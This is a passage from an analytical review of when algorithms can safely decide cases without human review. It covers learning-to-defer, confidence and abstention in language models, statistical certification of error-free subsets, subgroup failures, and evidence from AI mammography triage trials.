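One test of the method used criminal records and a simulated decision-maker that predicted who would reoffend. For younger defendants, the simulation reversed the decision-maker's answer 30% of the time. The trained system handed the decision-maker relatively few of the younger defendants' cases, and the best versions were more accurate than either the algorithm or the decision-maker alone.

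Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) allows any penalty for each outcome, so a planner can include λ directly. Penalties of λ for an algorithmic error, 1 for a human error and μ for a reading give the same rule for a single case as before. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), there are several experts, each with a known fee, and the case goes to the one with the lowest expected cost.

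Networks can't easily be trained on these costs directly. A small adjustment to a network usually changes no answers, and therefore no costs, so it doesn't show which way to adjust next. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to train on a smooth substitute for the true cost. With a good substitute and enough data, training leads to the right decisions. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mozannar and Sontag were the first to find a substitute with this property, and later researchers extended it to general costs. The choice of substitute matters in practice. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of the earlier method on photographs, it learned never to hand over a case.

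They also compared their method with one based on Raghu and colleagues' approach, which trains the algorithm separately and gives each case to whichever side has the higher estimated confidence. The task was to name the object in small photographs, and the people were online workers who were right about 95% of the time. The published percentages imply these results for every 10,000 photographs:

| | Trained together | Ranked by confidence |
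|---|---|---|
| Photographs automated | 5,167 | 7,948 |
| Algorithm's errors | 41 | 311 |
| People's errors | 330 | 180 |
| All errors | 371 | 491 |

Training together produces fewer weighted errors at any λ above about 0.6. But people have to look at 2,781 more photographs, which is about 23 for each error prevented at λ = 1. At λ = 3 it is only about four for each weighted error prevented, so the method is more attractive to a planner who gives algorithmic errors more weight. We can't tell from the table which method ranks photographs better, because the confidence method automated more of them. It would probably have made far fewer algorithmic errors if it had automated only 5,167.

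Mozannar and Sontag found a bigger advantage when training data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert, their method was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the confidence method. The two methods performed about equally well at detecting hate speech.

Okati and colleagues used an artificial task to measure how much of the improvement comes from dividing the cases and how much comes from training the algorithm and the hand-over rule together. The algorithm alone had an average loss of 0.0053. Adding the best hand-over rule, without changing the algorithm, reduced this to 0.0020, and training both together reduced it to 0.0009. Three-quarters of the total improvement came from dividing the cases. When they combined the jointly trained algorithm with the hand-over rule designed for the original one, the loss rose to 0.0031, which was worse than the 0.0020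 from using that rule with the original algorithm.

Alves and colleagues warn of a similar danger when staff are absent. A jointly trained algorithm is weakest on the cases it normally passes to people, so it does badly if it has to decide them itself. The planner also has to choose λ before training and retrain the system if λ changes, whereas with separate estimates of $f$ and $g$, a new λ only requires a new ranking. Joint training minimises the total cost, so it may accept a few algorithmic errors wherever people would make more. A planner therefore still has to check the automated set for algorithmic errors.

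### Confidence in language models

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so there is no single probability $m$ to rank by. One approach is to combine the probabilities the model assigns to each word or part of a word it generates. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the result depends on how they are combined and on the wording and length of the answer. Suppose one answer has ten words, each with a probability of 95%, and another has a single word with a probability of 80%. The long answer ranks below the short one if we multiply its probabilities, which gives 60%, but above it if we average them, which gives 95%.

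Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these scores on three language models and three sets of factual questions. They set the thresholds so that the same share of answers was withheld under each score. With word probabilities, 59% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

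Models can also be trained to decide for themselves when to abstain. One method gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer during training. In a test, about 84% of the questions the trained model declined were ones that the original model had got wrong, so it was no better than semantic entropy at choosing when to abstain. It had a lower error rate because the same training had also improved its answers.

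Zhang and colleagues therefore separated the two steps. They trained one model only to answer accurately, then trained a small second model, or probe, to predict from the first model's internal activity whether an answer was right. When answering the same share of questions, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than three methods that train a model to abstain. Its advantage over the strongest of the three was modest, with better results in 17 of 27 comparisons.

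The separate method also lets the planner choose the coverage. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the strongest abstaining model with different rewards, its coverage barely changed, so a planner couldn't get only its safest answers by changing the rewards. Models that abstain without special training also have their own cut-off. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Under Chow's rule, that cut-off would suit someone who considers a wrong answer about 4.3 times as bad as no answer (1/0.23), but a planner may need a much stricter one.

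A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time, and checking whether its answers agree can't detect such an error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that all four main types of detection method struggle with these errors. Errors that vary between attempts become much rarer as models get larger, but repeated errors stay about as common or increase. A repeated wrong answer has an entropy of zero, so it ranks among the answers that seem safest, and a single one can end the zero-error subset near the top of the ranking. A larger model could therefore make fewer errors on average without having a larger zero-error subset. However, different models often repeat different errors, and a probe that also used a second model's internal activity detected repeated errors much better.

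## Does zero errors in a test mean zero errors in use?

A planner who finds a subset of cases with zero errors in a test can conclude that the algorithm probably errs rarely on such cases, but not that it never errs. The more of these cases the test included, the rarer the planner can expect errors to be.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the algorithm's true error rate on a group of cases is ε, and the planner tests it on $n$ random cases from that group. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If ε is high, a clean test would be a fluke, so the planner can rule out any rate that gives it less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left, $u$, satisfies

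$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad u \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the invented task with 10,000 cases, the algorithm made no errors on the 4,000 easy ones, so its true rate there could still be 0.075%. People misread 1% of those cases. If the spare readings have no other use, the break-even weight at that rate is 0.01/0.00075, or about 13. A planner with λ = 100 needs to bring $u$ down to 0.01%, which takes 30,000 clean cases. In general, $3\lambda/n$ must not exceed the human error rate $f$, so

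$$n \ge \frac{3\lambda}{f}.$$

If each spare reading prevents 0.025 errors elsewhere, $f$ rises from 0.01 to 0.035 in this formula. The 4,000 clean cases then support a weight of up to 47, and a weight of λ = 100 requires about 8,600 clean cases. These figures are calculations for the invented task and don't come from a study.

A clean test supports automation only up to λ = $nf/3$, and not at every finite λ as a true zero would.

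The better people are at a group of cases, the larger the test has to be. In the earlier example, radiologists would miss one cancer and raise 100 false alarms among 10,000 low-risk women. If the planner counts only missed cancers, $f$ is 0.0001 and even λ = 1 requires 30,000 clean cases. If the planner also counts false alarms, treating 20 of them as equal to one missed cancer, the requirement falls to 5,000 clean cases for each unit of λ. Large screening programmes have that many past cases. In the German study, the software tagged about 262,000 examinations as normal.

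The rule of three is pessimistic because it uses the highest plausible error rate. A planner who only wants the lowest expected loss could use the average plausible rate. If every rate seemed equally likely before the test, that average is about $1/n$ after a test of $n$ cases with no errors, and the 4,000 easy cases support a weight of up to 40. The rule of three is better for a planner who has to convince people who doubt the algorithm.

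A good algorithm can also fail a strict test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 0.005%, half the limit for λ = 100, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The planner can allow one or two errors by making the test larger. With one error, the upper bound on the error rate is about $4.7/n$, so the test needs 47,000 cases. With two, it needs 63,000.

### A cut-off chosen by its results

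The rule of three assumes that the planner chose the group before seeing where the errors were. Raghu and colleagues instead set their cut-off just before the first error, so the group above it was certain to contain no errors.

A second test set of the same size and from the same source would show how much this overstates the algorithm's accuracy. If the two sets were merged into one ranking, the highest-ranked error would be equally likely to come from either set, so there is an even chance that the second set contains at least one error above the cut-off. On average it will contain about one. This is true however good the ranking is, because a better ranking puts more cases above the cut-off without reducing the number of errors expected among them.

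One error among thousands of cases may be acceptable. The $3/n$ limit roughly holds because the planner checked the cut-offs in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure. It would not hold if the planner tried many rankings, algorithms or groups and kept the one with the fewest errors. Suppose 20 groups each have an error rate high enough that the chance of an error-free test is only 5%. The chance that at least one group has an error-free test is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

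The simplest remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of cases and count the errors on a second, unseen set. If the second set has no errors above the cut-off, the rule of three applies to those cases. If somebody then moves the cut-off because of the results, the planner needs a third set.

The alternative is to use all the cases and adjust for every cut-off tried. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which covers when to accept a model's answers to mathematical problems, proves a guarantee for each approach. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the final count, but using all of it requires stronger evidence for each cut-off.

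### Certifying a cut-off

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, search for the best cut-off by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, so they test only about 13 cut-offs for 5,000 cases. They divide the permitted chance of a wrong guarantee equally among the cut-offs. If the total chance is 5%, the limit on the error rate after a test with no errors becomes $\ln(13/0.05)/n$, or about $5.6/n$. The search therefore nearly doubles the number of error-free cases the planner needs.

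They tried the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using a network that was wrong on 6.5% of them. They could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on 78% of the photographs, with a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong, and the error rate on new photographs was 0.9%. This is a large improvement, but if people also err 1% of the time, a 1% limit supports automation only if algorithmic errors are weighted no more heavily than human errors (λ at most 1).

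Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each cut-off as a hypothesis to test. One version of their method works as follows for a planner with λ = 10, in a task where people misread 1% of cases:

1. Set the limit on the algorithm's error rate at 0.1%, and accept a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong.
2. Fix the algorithm, the triage score and a list of cut-offs, from the strictest to the loosest.
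3. Collect new cases with reference answers, here 20,000, and count the cases and errors above each cut-off.
4. For each cut-off, calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly 0.1%.
5. Go down the list while that chance is 5% or less. Stop at the first cut-off that fails, and use the last one that passed.

| Cut-off | Cases above it | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 0.1% | Result |
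|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,000 | 0 | 1.8% | passes |
| Second | 6,000 | 1 | 1.7% | passes |
| Third | 8,000 | 2 | 1.4% | passes |
| Loosest | 10,000 | 7 | 22% | fails |

The planner can automate the 40% of cases above the third cut-off. The algorithm made two errors there in the test, which is consistent with a true error rate below 0.1%. If zero errors had been required, the planner could have automated only the cases above the strictest cut-off, which is half as many cases.

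The fixed order makes this efficient. The certificate can be wrong only if the first truly unsafe cut-off on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A planner who wanted to pick freely among the four would have to divide the 5% by four. Each cut-off would then need a figure of 1.25% or less, and none would pass.

The guarantee holds only if the new cases are independent of each other and come from the same population as future cases. The reference answers must also be correct, and nobody may change the algorithm, the score or the list after seeing the errors. Low limits are also harder to meet. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the limit at 15% when they demonstrated the method on a large photo collection with 5,000 test cases.

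### Guarantees that hold on average

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the expected error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this is an average over both the test sets a planner might have drawn and the future case. An unlucky test set could therefore still produce a bad cut-off. If there are $k$ errors above the cut-off among $n$ test cases, including the cases below it, the method accepts the cut-off when

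$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

is within the limit. With no errors this is $1/(n+1)$, or about one error in the next $n$ cases, which agrees with the argument about two test sets.

This formula counts errors per case in the whole workload. A planner often wants to limit errors per automated case instead, but the method's proof doesn't cover that. The proof requires that a stricter cut-off never makes the result worse, and errors per automated case can rise when the cut-off tightens, as they did in the previous section's table of ten cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the guarantee can fail by any amount when this requirement isn't met.

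Researchers have since found ways around the problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds an allowance that depends on how far the cut-off moves when one test case is removed. The allowance is small if the ranking is good, but it may still be too large for a planner with a strict limit. With 20,000 test cases, if the biggest such move averages ten places in the ranking, the allowance is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the whole limit in the example above.

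The method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) can limit either kind of error rate without adjusting for the number of cut-offs, though again only on average. The method in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage, which is useful to a planner because a very safe cut-off may automate too few cases to be worthwhile.

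### When the reference answer is wrong

All these methods count errors against the reference answer, so a wrong reference answer can hide a mistake by the algorithm or invent one.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show how much a test's error count can depend on the choice of reference answer. They ran Google's software on the past mammograms of 115,973 British women. The software caught 91.3% of the cancers that radiologists found at that screening, but only 54.1% when cancers that appeared over the next 39 months are included. The published rates imply about 76 missed cancers by the first standard and about 920 by the second.

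Many of the later cancers were probably invisible or not yet present, so 920 overstates the software's mistakes. The first human reader caught only 43.7% by the same standard. But the first standard leaves out every cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. It also counts the software's flags as false alarms for about 280 women whose cancers appeared later.

Reference answers can be much less accurate for some diseases than for others. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". According to a radiologist's later review, the labels correctly marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. An algorithm that called every case of degenerative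 joint disease normal would therefore have been scored as correct on 40% of them.

A planner can ask experts to re-examine every apparent error and remove those where the reference answer was wrong. But if the experts re-examine only those cases, the algorithm's measured error rate can only fall, because they will miss any case where the algorithm and the reference gave the same wrong answer. Experts therefore also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

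The rule of three also applies to that sample. Suppose an algorithm agrees with the reference answer on 30,000 cases, and experts recheck 1,000 of them and find nothing wrong. Without other evidence that the reference answers are reliable, the planner can rule out only error rates above 0.3%. If people err 1% of the time, that supports a weight of about 3, not the 100 that 30,000 verified cases would support. So the number of carefully checked answers can matter more than the size of the test.

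### Other machines, other places, later years

A test measures how an algorithm performs on cases like those in the test. The retinopathy algorithm's zero-error subset fell from 44% of photographs to 10% on a second dataset, partly because the reference answers were noisier. Different equipment can also change the results.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 past mammograms from one Swiss screening programme that used three makes of X-ray machine. The software scores each examination up to 100. The researchers looked for the best threshold for calling an examination suspicious, first for all machines together and then for each machine.

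| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Cancers flagged, common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Cancers flagged, machine's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the common threshold, the software failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found. Twelve of the 16 were on Philips images, which made up a quarter of the total. According to an executive at the company that makes the software, its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. There were only 35 cancers on the Philips images, so the true share of cancers the software would flag on such images with the common threshold could be anywhere from 48% to 81%.

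A planner who let this software clear all low scores would automate a larger share of the Philips images than of the others, even though a low score is weaker evidence of health on a Philips image. Separate thresholds reduced the gap but didn't close it, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the software.

The same software can also start to produce different results. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British programme in which software recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold and 13.0% after local adjustment. The recall rate then roughly tripled when the programme upgraded the software on its mammography machines.

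Time had a similar effect in the study by Kelly and colleagues. They set a threshold using data from 2016 and tested it at two London screening services in 2023, without affecting any woman's care. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times as many as the first human readers recalled, so the researchers had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

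A sudden rise in recalls is easy to notice. If the change had gone the other way, the software would have cleared more women with cancer, and finding out could have taken years. This matters for any threshold based on data from one site. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the threshold below which software clears mammograms without human review, using 114,229 examinations from a single site. Another site could use the method but would need to check the threshold on its own images.

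Statistical corrections can repair some certificates after a change. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Available Guardrails* on programs that sort requests by what the user wants. The target was for at least 90% of the automated answers to be right. When requests that fit none of the program's categories became much more common, accuracy fell to 75%. Giving more weight to test cases of this kind raised accuracy to 94%, but coverage fell to 46%.

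Reweighting couldn't help when similar requests started to need different answers, because the requests didn't show the change. After a small change of this kind, new reference answers restored accuracy but roughly halved coverage. After a change twice as large, the researchers could not certify any cut-off.

### Small groups inside a clean set

The case against averages also applies to the automated set. Suppose that 100 of the 4,000 easy cases come from a new type of camera, on which the algorithm errs 2% of the time. There is a 13% chance that it makes no errors on those 100, in which case the whole set may show no errors. Even the true average error rate over all 4,000 would be only 0.05%, low enough to automate the set at λ = 13. But on the new camera the algorithm makes twice as many errors as people do, so even a planner with λ = 1 should leave those cases to people.

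A planner who weights algorithmic errors heavily would tighten the cut-off for automation, which is the usual way to make the automated set safer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that this helps some groups much less than others. They trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and accepted a model's prediction only when its confidence was above a cut-off. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as they raised the cut-off.

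In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was wrong more often in that group when it was more confident.

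This happens when a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. One of the datasets covered fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and so clear patients who have fluid but no tube yet. Those patients most need a diagnosis, and a stricter confidence cut-off won't stop the model from clearing them if it rates them as very likely to be healthy.

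Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any threshold was applied. With those models, a stricter threshold improved accuracy in every group. But this training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and that is often not recorded.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar problem in software that looks for collapsed lungs. Overall, the software had a 0.87 chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. The figure was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without a drain. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients doctors had already treated.

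The second example was an algorithm that caught 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, but they accounted for about 4 of the 12 that the algorithm missed.

A radiologist noticed the chest drains by looking through the software's mistakes. A zero-error subset gives a planner no mistakes to look through. The best substitute is the errors just below the cut-off, since they may show a pattern that also exists above it. The researchers also tried automatically sorting images into clusters with high and low error rates. This separated patients with and without drains fairly well, but it didn't find the worn joints in the bone and joint X-rays.

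Comparing results by age, sex or ethnicity would have missed the drains too. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medical software sometimes fails on groups that developers' records don't identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about subtle differences in how an image was taken, which clinics don't usually log.

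Groups can also differ in how many of their cases are automated. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to be less certain about groups that were rare in the training data, so people decide more of those groups' cases. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines the same effect in image classifiers, where using a single cut-off can mean that a smaller share of cases is automated for some groups than for others. Whether this harms a group depends on who does better on its cases, people or the algorithm.

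Not every study finds gaps between groups. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 579,583 American examinations from before and after clinics introduced screening software. Cancer detection rose by 20% to 23% in every racial and breast-density group chosen in advance for analysis. This is encouraging, but most of the researchers work for the software's maker, and a radiologist decided every case, with the software mainly prompting a second look at suspicious images. An algorithm that clears women without a radiologist could still miss more cancers in one group than in another.

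### How many cases does each group need?

The formula $n \ge 3\lambda/f$ applies separately to each group, with the human error rate for that group. At λ = 10 and $f$ = 1%, a planner needs 3,000 clean cases from every group. A random test contains few cases from a small group, so the whole test has to be much larger:

| Group's share of the automated set | Random clean cases needed in total |
|---|---|
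| 50% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 2.5% | 120,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |

If the planner knows which cases belong to a small group, it is cheaper to collect 3,000 of them directly. But a random test also covers groups that nobody has thought of. If 120,000 random cases contain no errors, the error rate in any one group that makes up 2.5% of them is probably below 0.1%.

Even large studies can be too small to assess some groups. Kelly and colleagues saw no notable differences in the software's performance between ethnic groups. But only 1,132 of the 115,973 women in their study were of mixed ethnicity. At the overall rate, that group would have had about 20 cancers, so the researchers couldn't show that the software was as good as the first reader at finding cancer in it.

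A planner who wants to be 95% sure about all groups at once needs more cases from each. In the example, the number of error-free cases needed rises from 3,000 for one group to 4,600 each for five groups and 6,900 each for fifty.

Priye and colleagues calculated how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of certifying a group when the algorithm does make some errors. Their limit was an error rate of 10%. If the true rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 automated test cases, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, fifty groups need 13,407 each. The number of groups therefore matters much less than how far the error rate is below the limit.

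Merging small groups makes them easier to certify, but it can hide the differences the planner was looking for. When the researchers allowed only merges between related types of request, coverage was 17 to 25 percentage points lower than with free merging. They advise against merging groups that matter for fairness or have a legal definition. If such a group is too small to certify, the planner has to collect more cases from it or leave it to people.

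## What happened where machines cleared part of the cases alone?

In the largest studies of software that clears cases, radiologists also read the cases it cleared. This protected patients and let researchers count what the software missed. The figures therefore show what would have happened if no radiologist had read those cases.

### The Córdoba trial

The AITIC trial ran in a public breast screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. Transpara, a commercial program, scored the examinations of 31,301 women for risk on a scale of 1 to 10. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the researchers applied two strategies to every examination. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without software. In the AI strategy, the software cleared examinations scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists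 read the rest with its help. Women had further tests if either strategy flagged them, so no one in the trial depended on the software alone.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy had a coverage of 63.6% and found 15% more cancers than standard reading (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls also rose, by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had decided beforehand that the strategy should be no more than 5% worse than standard reading on either measure. It easily met that limit for cancers but failed to meet it for recalls.

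About 13% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies. Based on the published rates, the AI strategy raised about 190 more false alarms and found 30 more cancers, or six to seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That is worthwhile if a missed cancer is as bad as 18 to 35 false alarms, the range implied by the Dutch screening data. However, the percentages for each type of cancer imply that only 16 of the 30 extra cancers were invasive. The other 14 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some *in situ* cancers never spread, so finding them doesn't always help the woman.

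### The weight at which the two strategies are equal

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Standard reading missed 54 of them and the AI strategy missed 24. Radiologists had read the examinations of 13 of those 24 women, and the software had cleared the other 11. If missed cancers are the only errors that count, the strategies are equally good when

$$54 = 13 + 11\lambda, \qquad \text{so} \quad \lambda^* = \frac{41}{11} \approx 3.7.$$

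A planner with a λ below 3.7 should prefer the AI strategy, even if the freed readings have no other use. The survey of Danish radiology staff found a ratio of 1.7, well below that threshold.

This result rests on only 11 cancers in the automated set. The expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5 to 20, and that uncertainty alone puts the break-even weight between about 2 and 7.5. The break-even weight also depends on which errors the planner counts. It falls to 2.9 if false alarms are included, with 20 of them equal to one missed cancer. Counting only invasive cancers gives a weight of about 2.5 if all 11 were invasive, and a higher one if some were not.

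*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. This leaves out the 13 that radiologists missed while using the software. Without them, the break-even weight would appear to be 4.9. The article also notes that the software isn't certified for clearing examinations alone.

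### Where the extra cancers came from

Because the software could only clear women, all 228 cancers that the AI strategy found were in the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read. Standard reading found 187 cancers in those examinations and another 11 in the ones the software cleared. The AI strategy therefore found 41 more cancers where radiologists worked with the software, but missed 11 where the software worked alone.

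A programme can have that help without automating anything, as the Córdoba unit did before the trial. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) examined a year of double reading there, starting in March 2021, in which readers used the software as support.

The trial's figures also allow estimates for arrangements the researchers didn't test. ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the missed cancers were each spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which is consistent with 10 of the 11 in the automated set. If so, a single radiologist would have found about six of the 11 on average. In the last three rows below, two radiologists read the higher-risk examinations with the software's help.

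| Who reads the low-risk examinations | Cancers found | Missed by radiologists | Missed by software | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no software anywhere | 198 | 54 | 0 | 62,602 |
| Nobody | 228 | 13 | 11 | 22,768 |
| One radiologist (estimate) | 234 | 18 | 0 | 42,685 |
| Two radiologists (estimate) | 239 | 13 | 0 | 62,602 |

The last row shows that the additional cancers were found with the software's help and that automation missed some. A planner who compares only the first two rows will wrongly credit automation with the gain. The weight of 3.7 is right for a planner choosing only between the trial's two strategies, but it doesn't show whether the low-risk examinations should go unread.

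### What the unread examinations saved

For the low-risk examinations alone, the planner has to compare 11 missed cancers with 39,834 saved readings. The radiologists' own misses in this group count as zero, because nobody else could have found a cancer there. Leaving false alarms aside, automation is therefore worthwhile only if radiologists can use the freed readings to find enough cancers elsewhere, at least one per 3,600 readings at λ = 1 or one per 1,200 at λ = 3.

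Whether they can depends on the programme:

- If the readings have no other use, people should read the low-risk examinations at any λ above zero.
- If another clinic reads each examination only once, it could use them for second readings. At the Dutch rate of one extra cancer per 1,800 second readings, they would find about 22 cancers, for a break-even weight of 2.
- If a shortage of radiologists is preventing women from being screened, the same readings would cover 19,917 more women under standard double reading. At 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women, they would find about 125, for a break-even weight of about 11.

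Córdoba already reads everything twice, so a third reading of the other examinations would probably find fewer cancers than the Dutch rate suggests. A compromise would be to read each low-risk examination once. That would recover about six of the 11 cancers, at 3,300 readings per cancer, and a second reading would recover the other five, at about 4,000 readings per cancer.

The reduction in readings also overstates the time saved, because easy examinations take less time to read. The researchers had planned to multiply the number of readings by the average time for each, according to trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, but the published workload figure counts only the readings. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal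 and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, the Córdoba strategy would save about half of the reading time, compared with 63.6% of the readings. That is about 430 hours, or 39 hours for each cancer missed in the automated set.

Some of the time saved would have to go into other checks. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the researchers as saying that a programme in which no radiologist reads some examinations would first need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software.

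### Two kinds of image, two different answers

The programme used two kinds of imaging. Of the 31,301 women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a three-dimensional picture of the breast. The software cleared a similar share of each, but nine of the 11 cancers it missed were in tomosynthesis examinations. The published rates imply these results:

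| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared by software | 10,760 | 9,150 |
| Cancers among them | 2 | 9 |
| Examinations cleared per missed cancer | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| Cancers gained where radiologists read with software | 30 | 11 |
| Break-even weight of the whole strategy | 15 | 1.2 |

A planner with λ = 3 who looks only at the overall weight of 3.7 would use the AI strategy for everyone. If the planner looked at each kind of image separately, they would use it for mammography and keep radiologists on all the tomosynthesis examinations. The weight of 15 is very rough because it depends on two cancers. But if the software were equally likely to miss a cancer in either kind of examination it cleared, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least nine of the 11 missed cancers being in tomosynthesis.

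The narrower comparison also supports assessing mammography and tomosynthesis separately. Finding each cancer would take about 10,800 readings of the cleared mammograms, but about 2,000 of the cleared tomosynthesis examinations. The tomosynthesis figure is close to the Dutch rate for second readings, which many programmes already consider worth paying for.

Tomosynthesis may not always cause this problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only those that the software rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the 11 cancers were 5.6% of those that standard reading found. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should therefore test the software on its own images.

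### Cancers that neither strategy found

The 252 cancers don't include any that both strategies missed. Some of those missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening, and these are called *interval cancers*. The trial can't show which strategy would have led to more of them, because it used both on every woman.

These missing cancers would lower the break-even weight. If both strategies missed a cancer in an examination that radiologists read either way, it adds one human error to each side and changes nothing. But if the cancer was in the automated set, it adds one human error to the standard strategy and one algorithmic error to the AI strategy. With $n$ such cancers, the break-even weight becomes

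$$\lambda^* = \frac{41+n}{11+n}.$$

With $n$ = 20 it falls from 3.7 to 2.0, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Twenty is conceivable, since the standard group in the large Swedish randomised trial had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which would mean about 55 in Córdoba. But many interval cancers are invisible at screening, and some of the 55 would be in examinations that radiologists read under both strategies.

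The Swedish trial could compare interval cancers because it assigned each woman to only one strategy. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group, 12% fewer than with standard reading (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the software group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

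But a radiologist still read every examination in that trial, although the software reduced reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving low-risk women one reading instead of two. It doesn't show what would happen if nobody read their images. Finding that out would require a randomised trial that leaves some examinations unread.

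### What German radiologists found in examinations tagged "normal"

In the much larger German study, radiologists read all 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women, 45 of whom had cancer. That is one cancer for every 5,800 tagged examinations, compared with one for every 1,800 that the software cleared in Córdoba.

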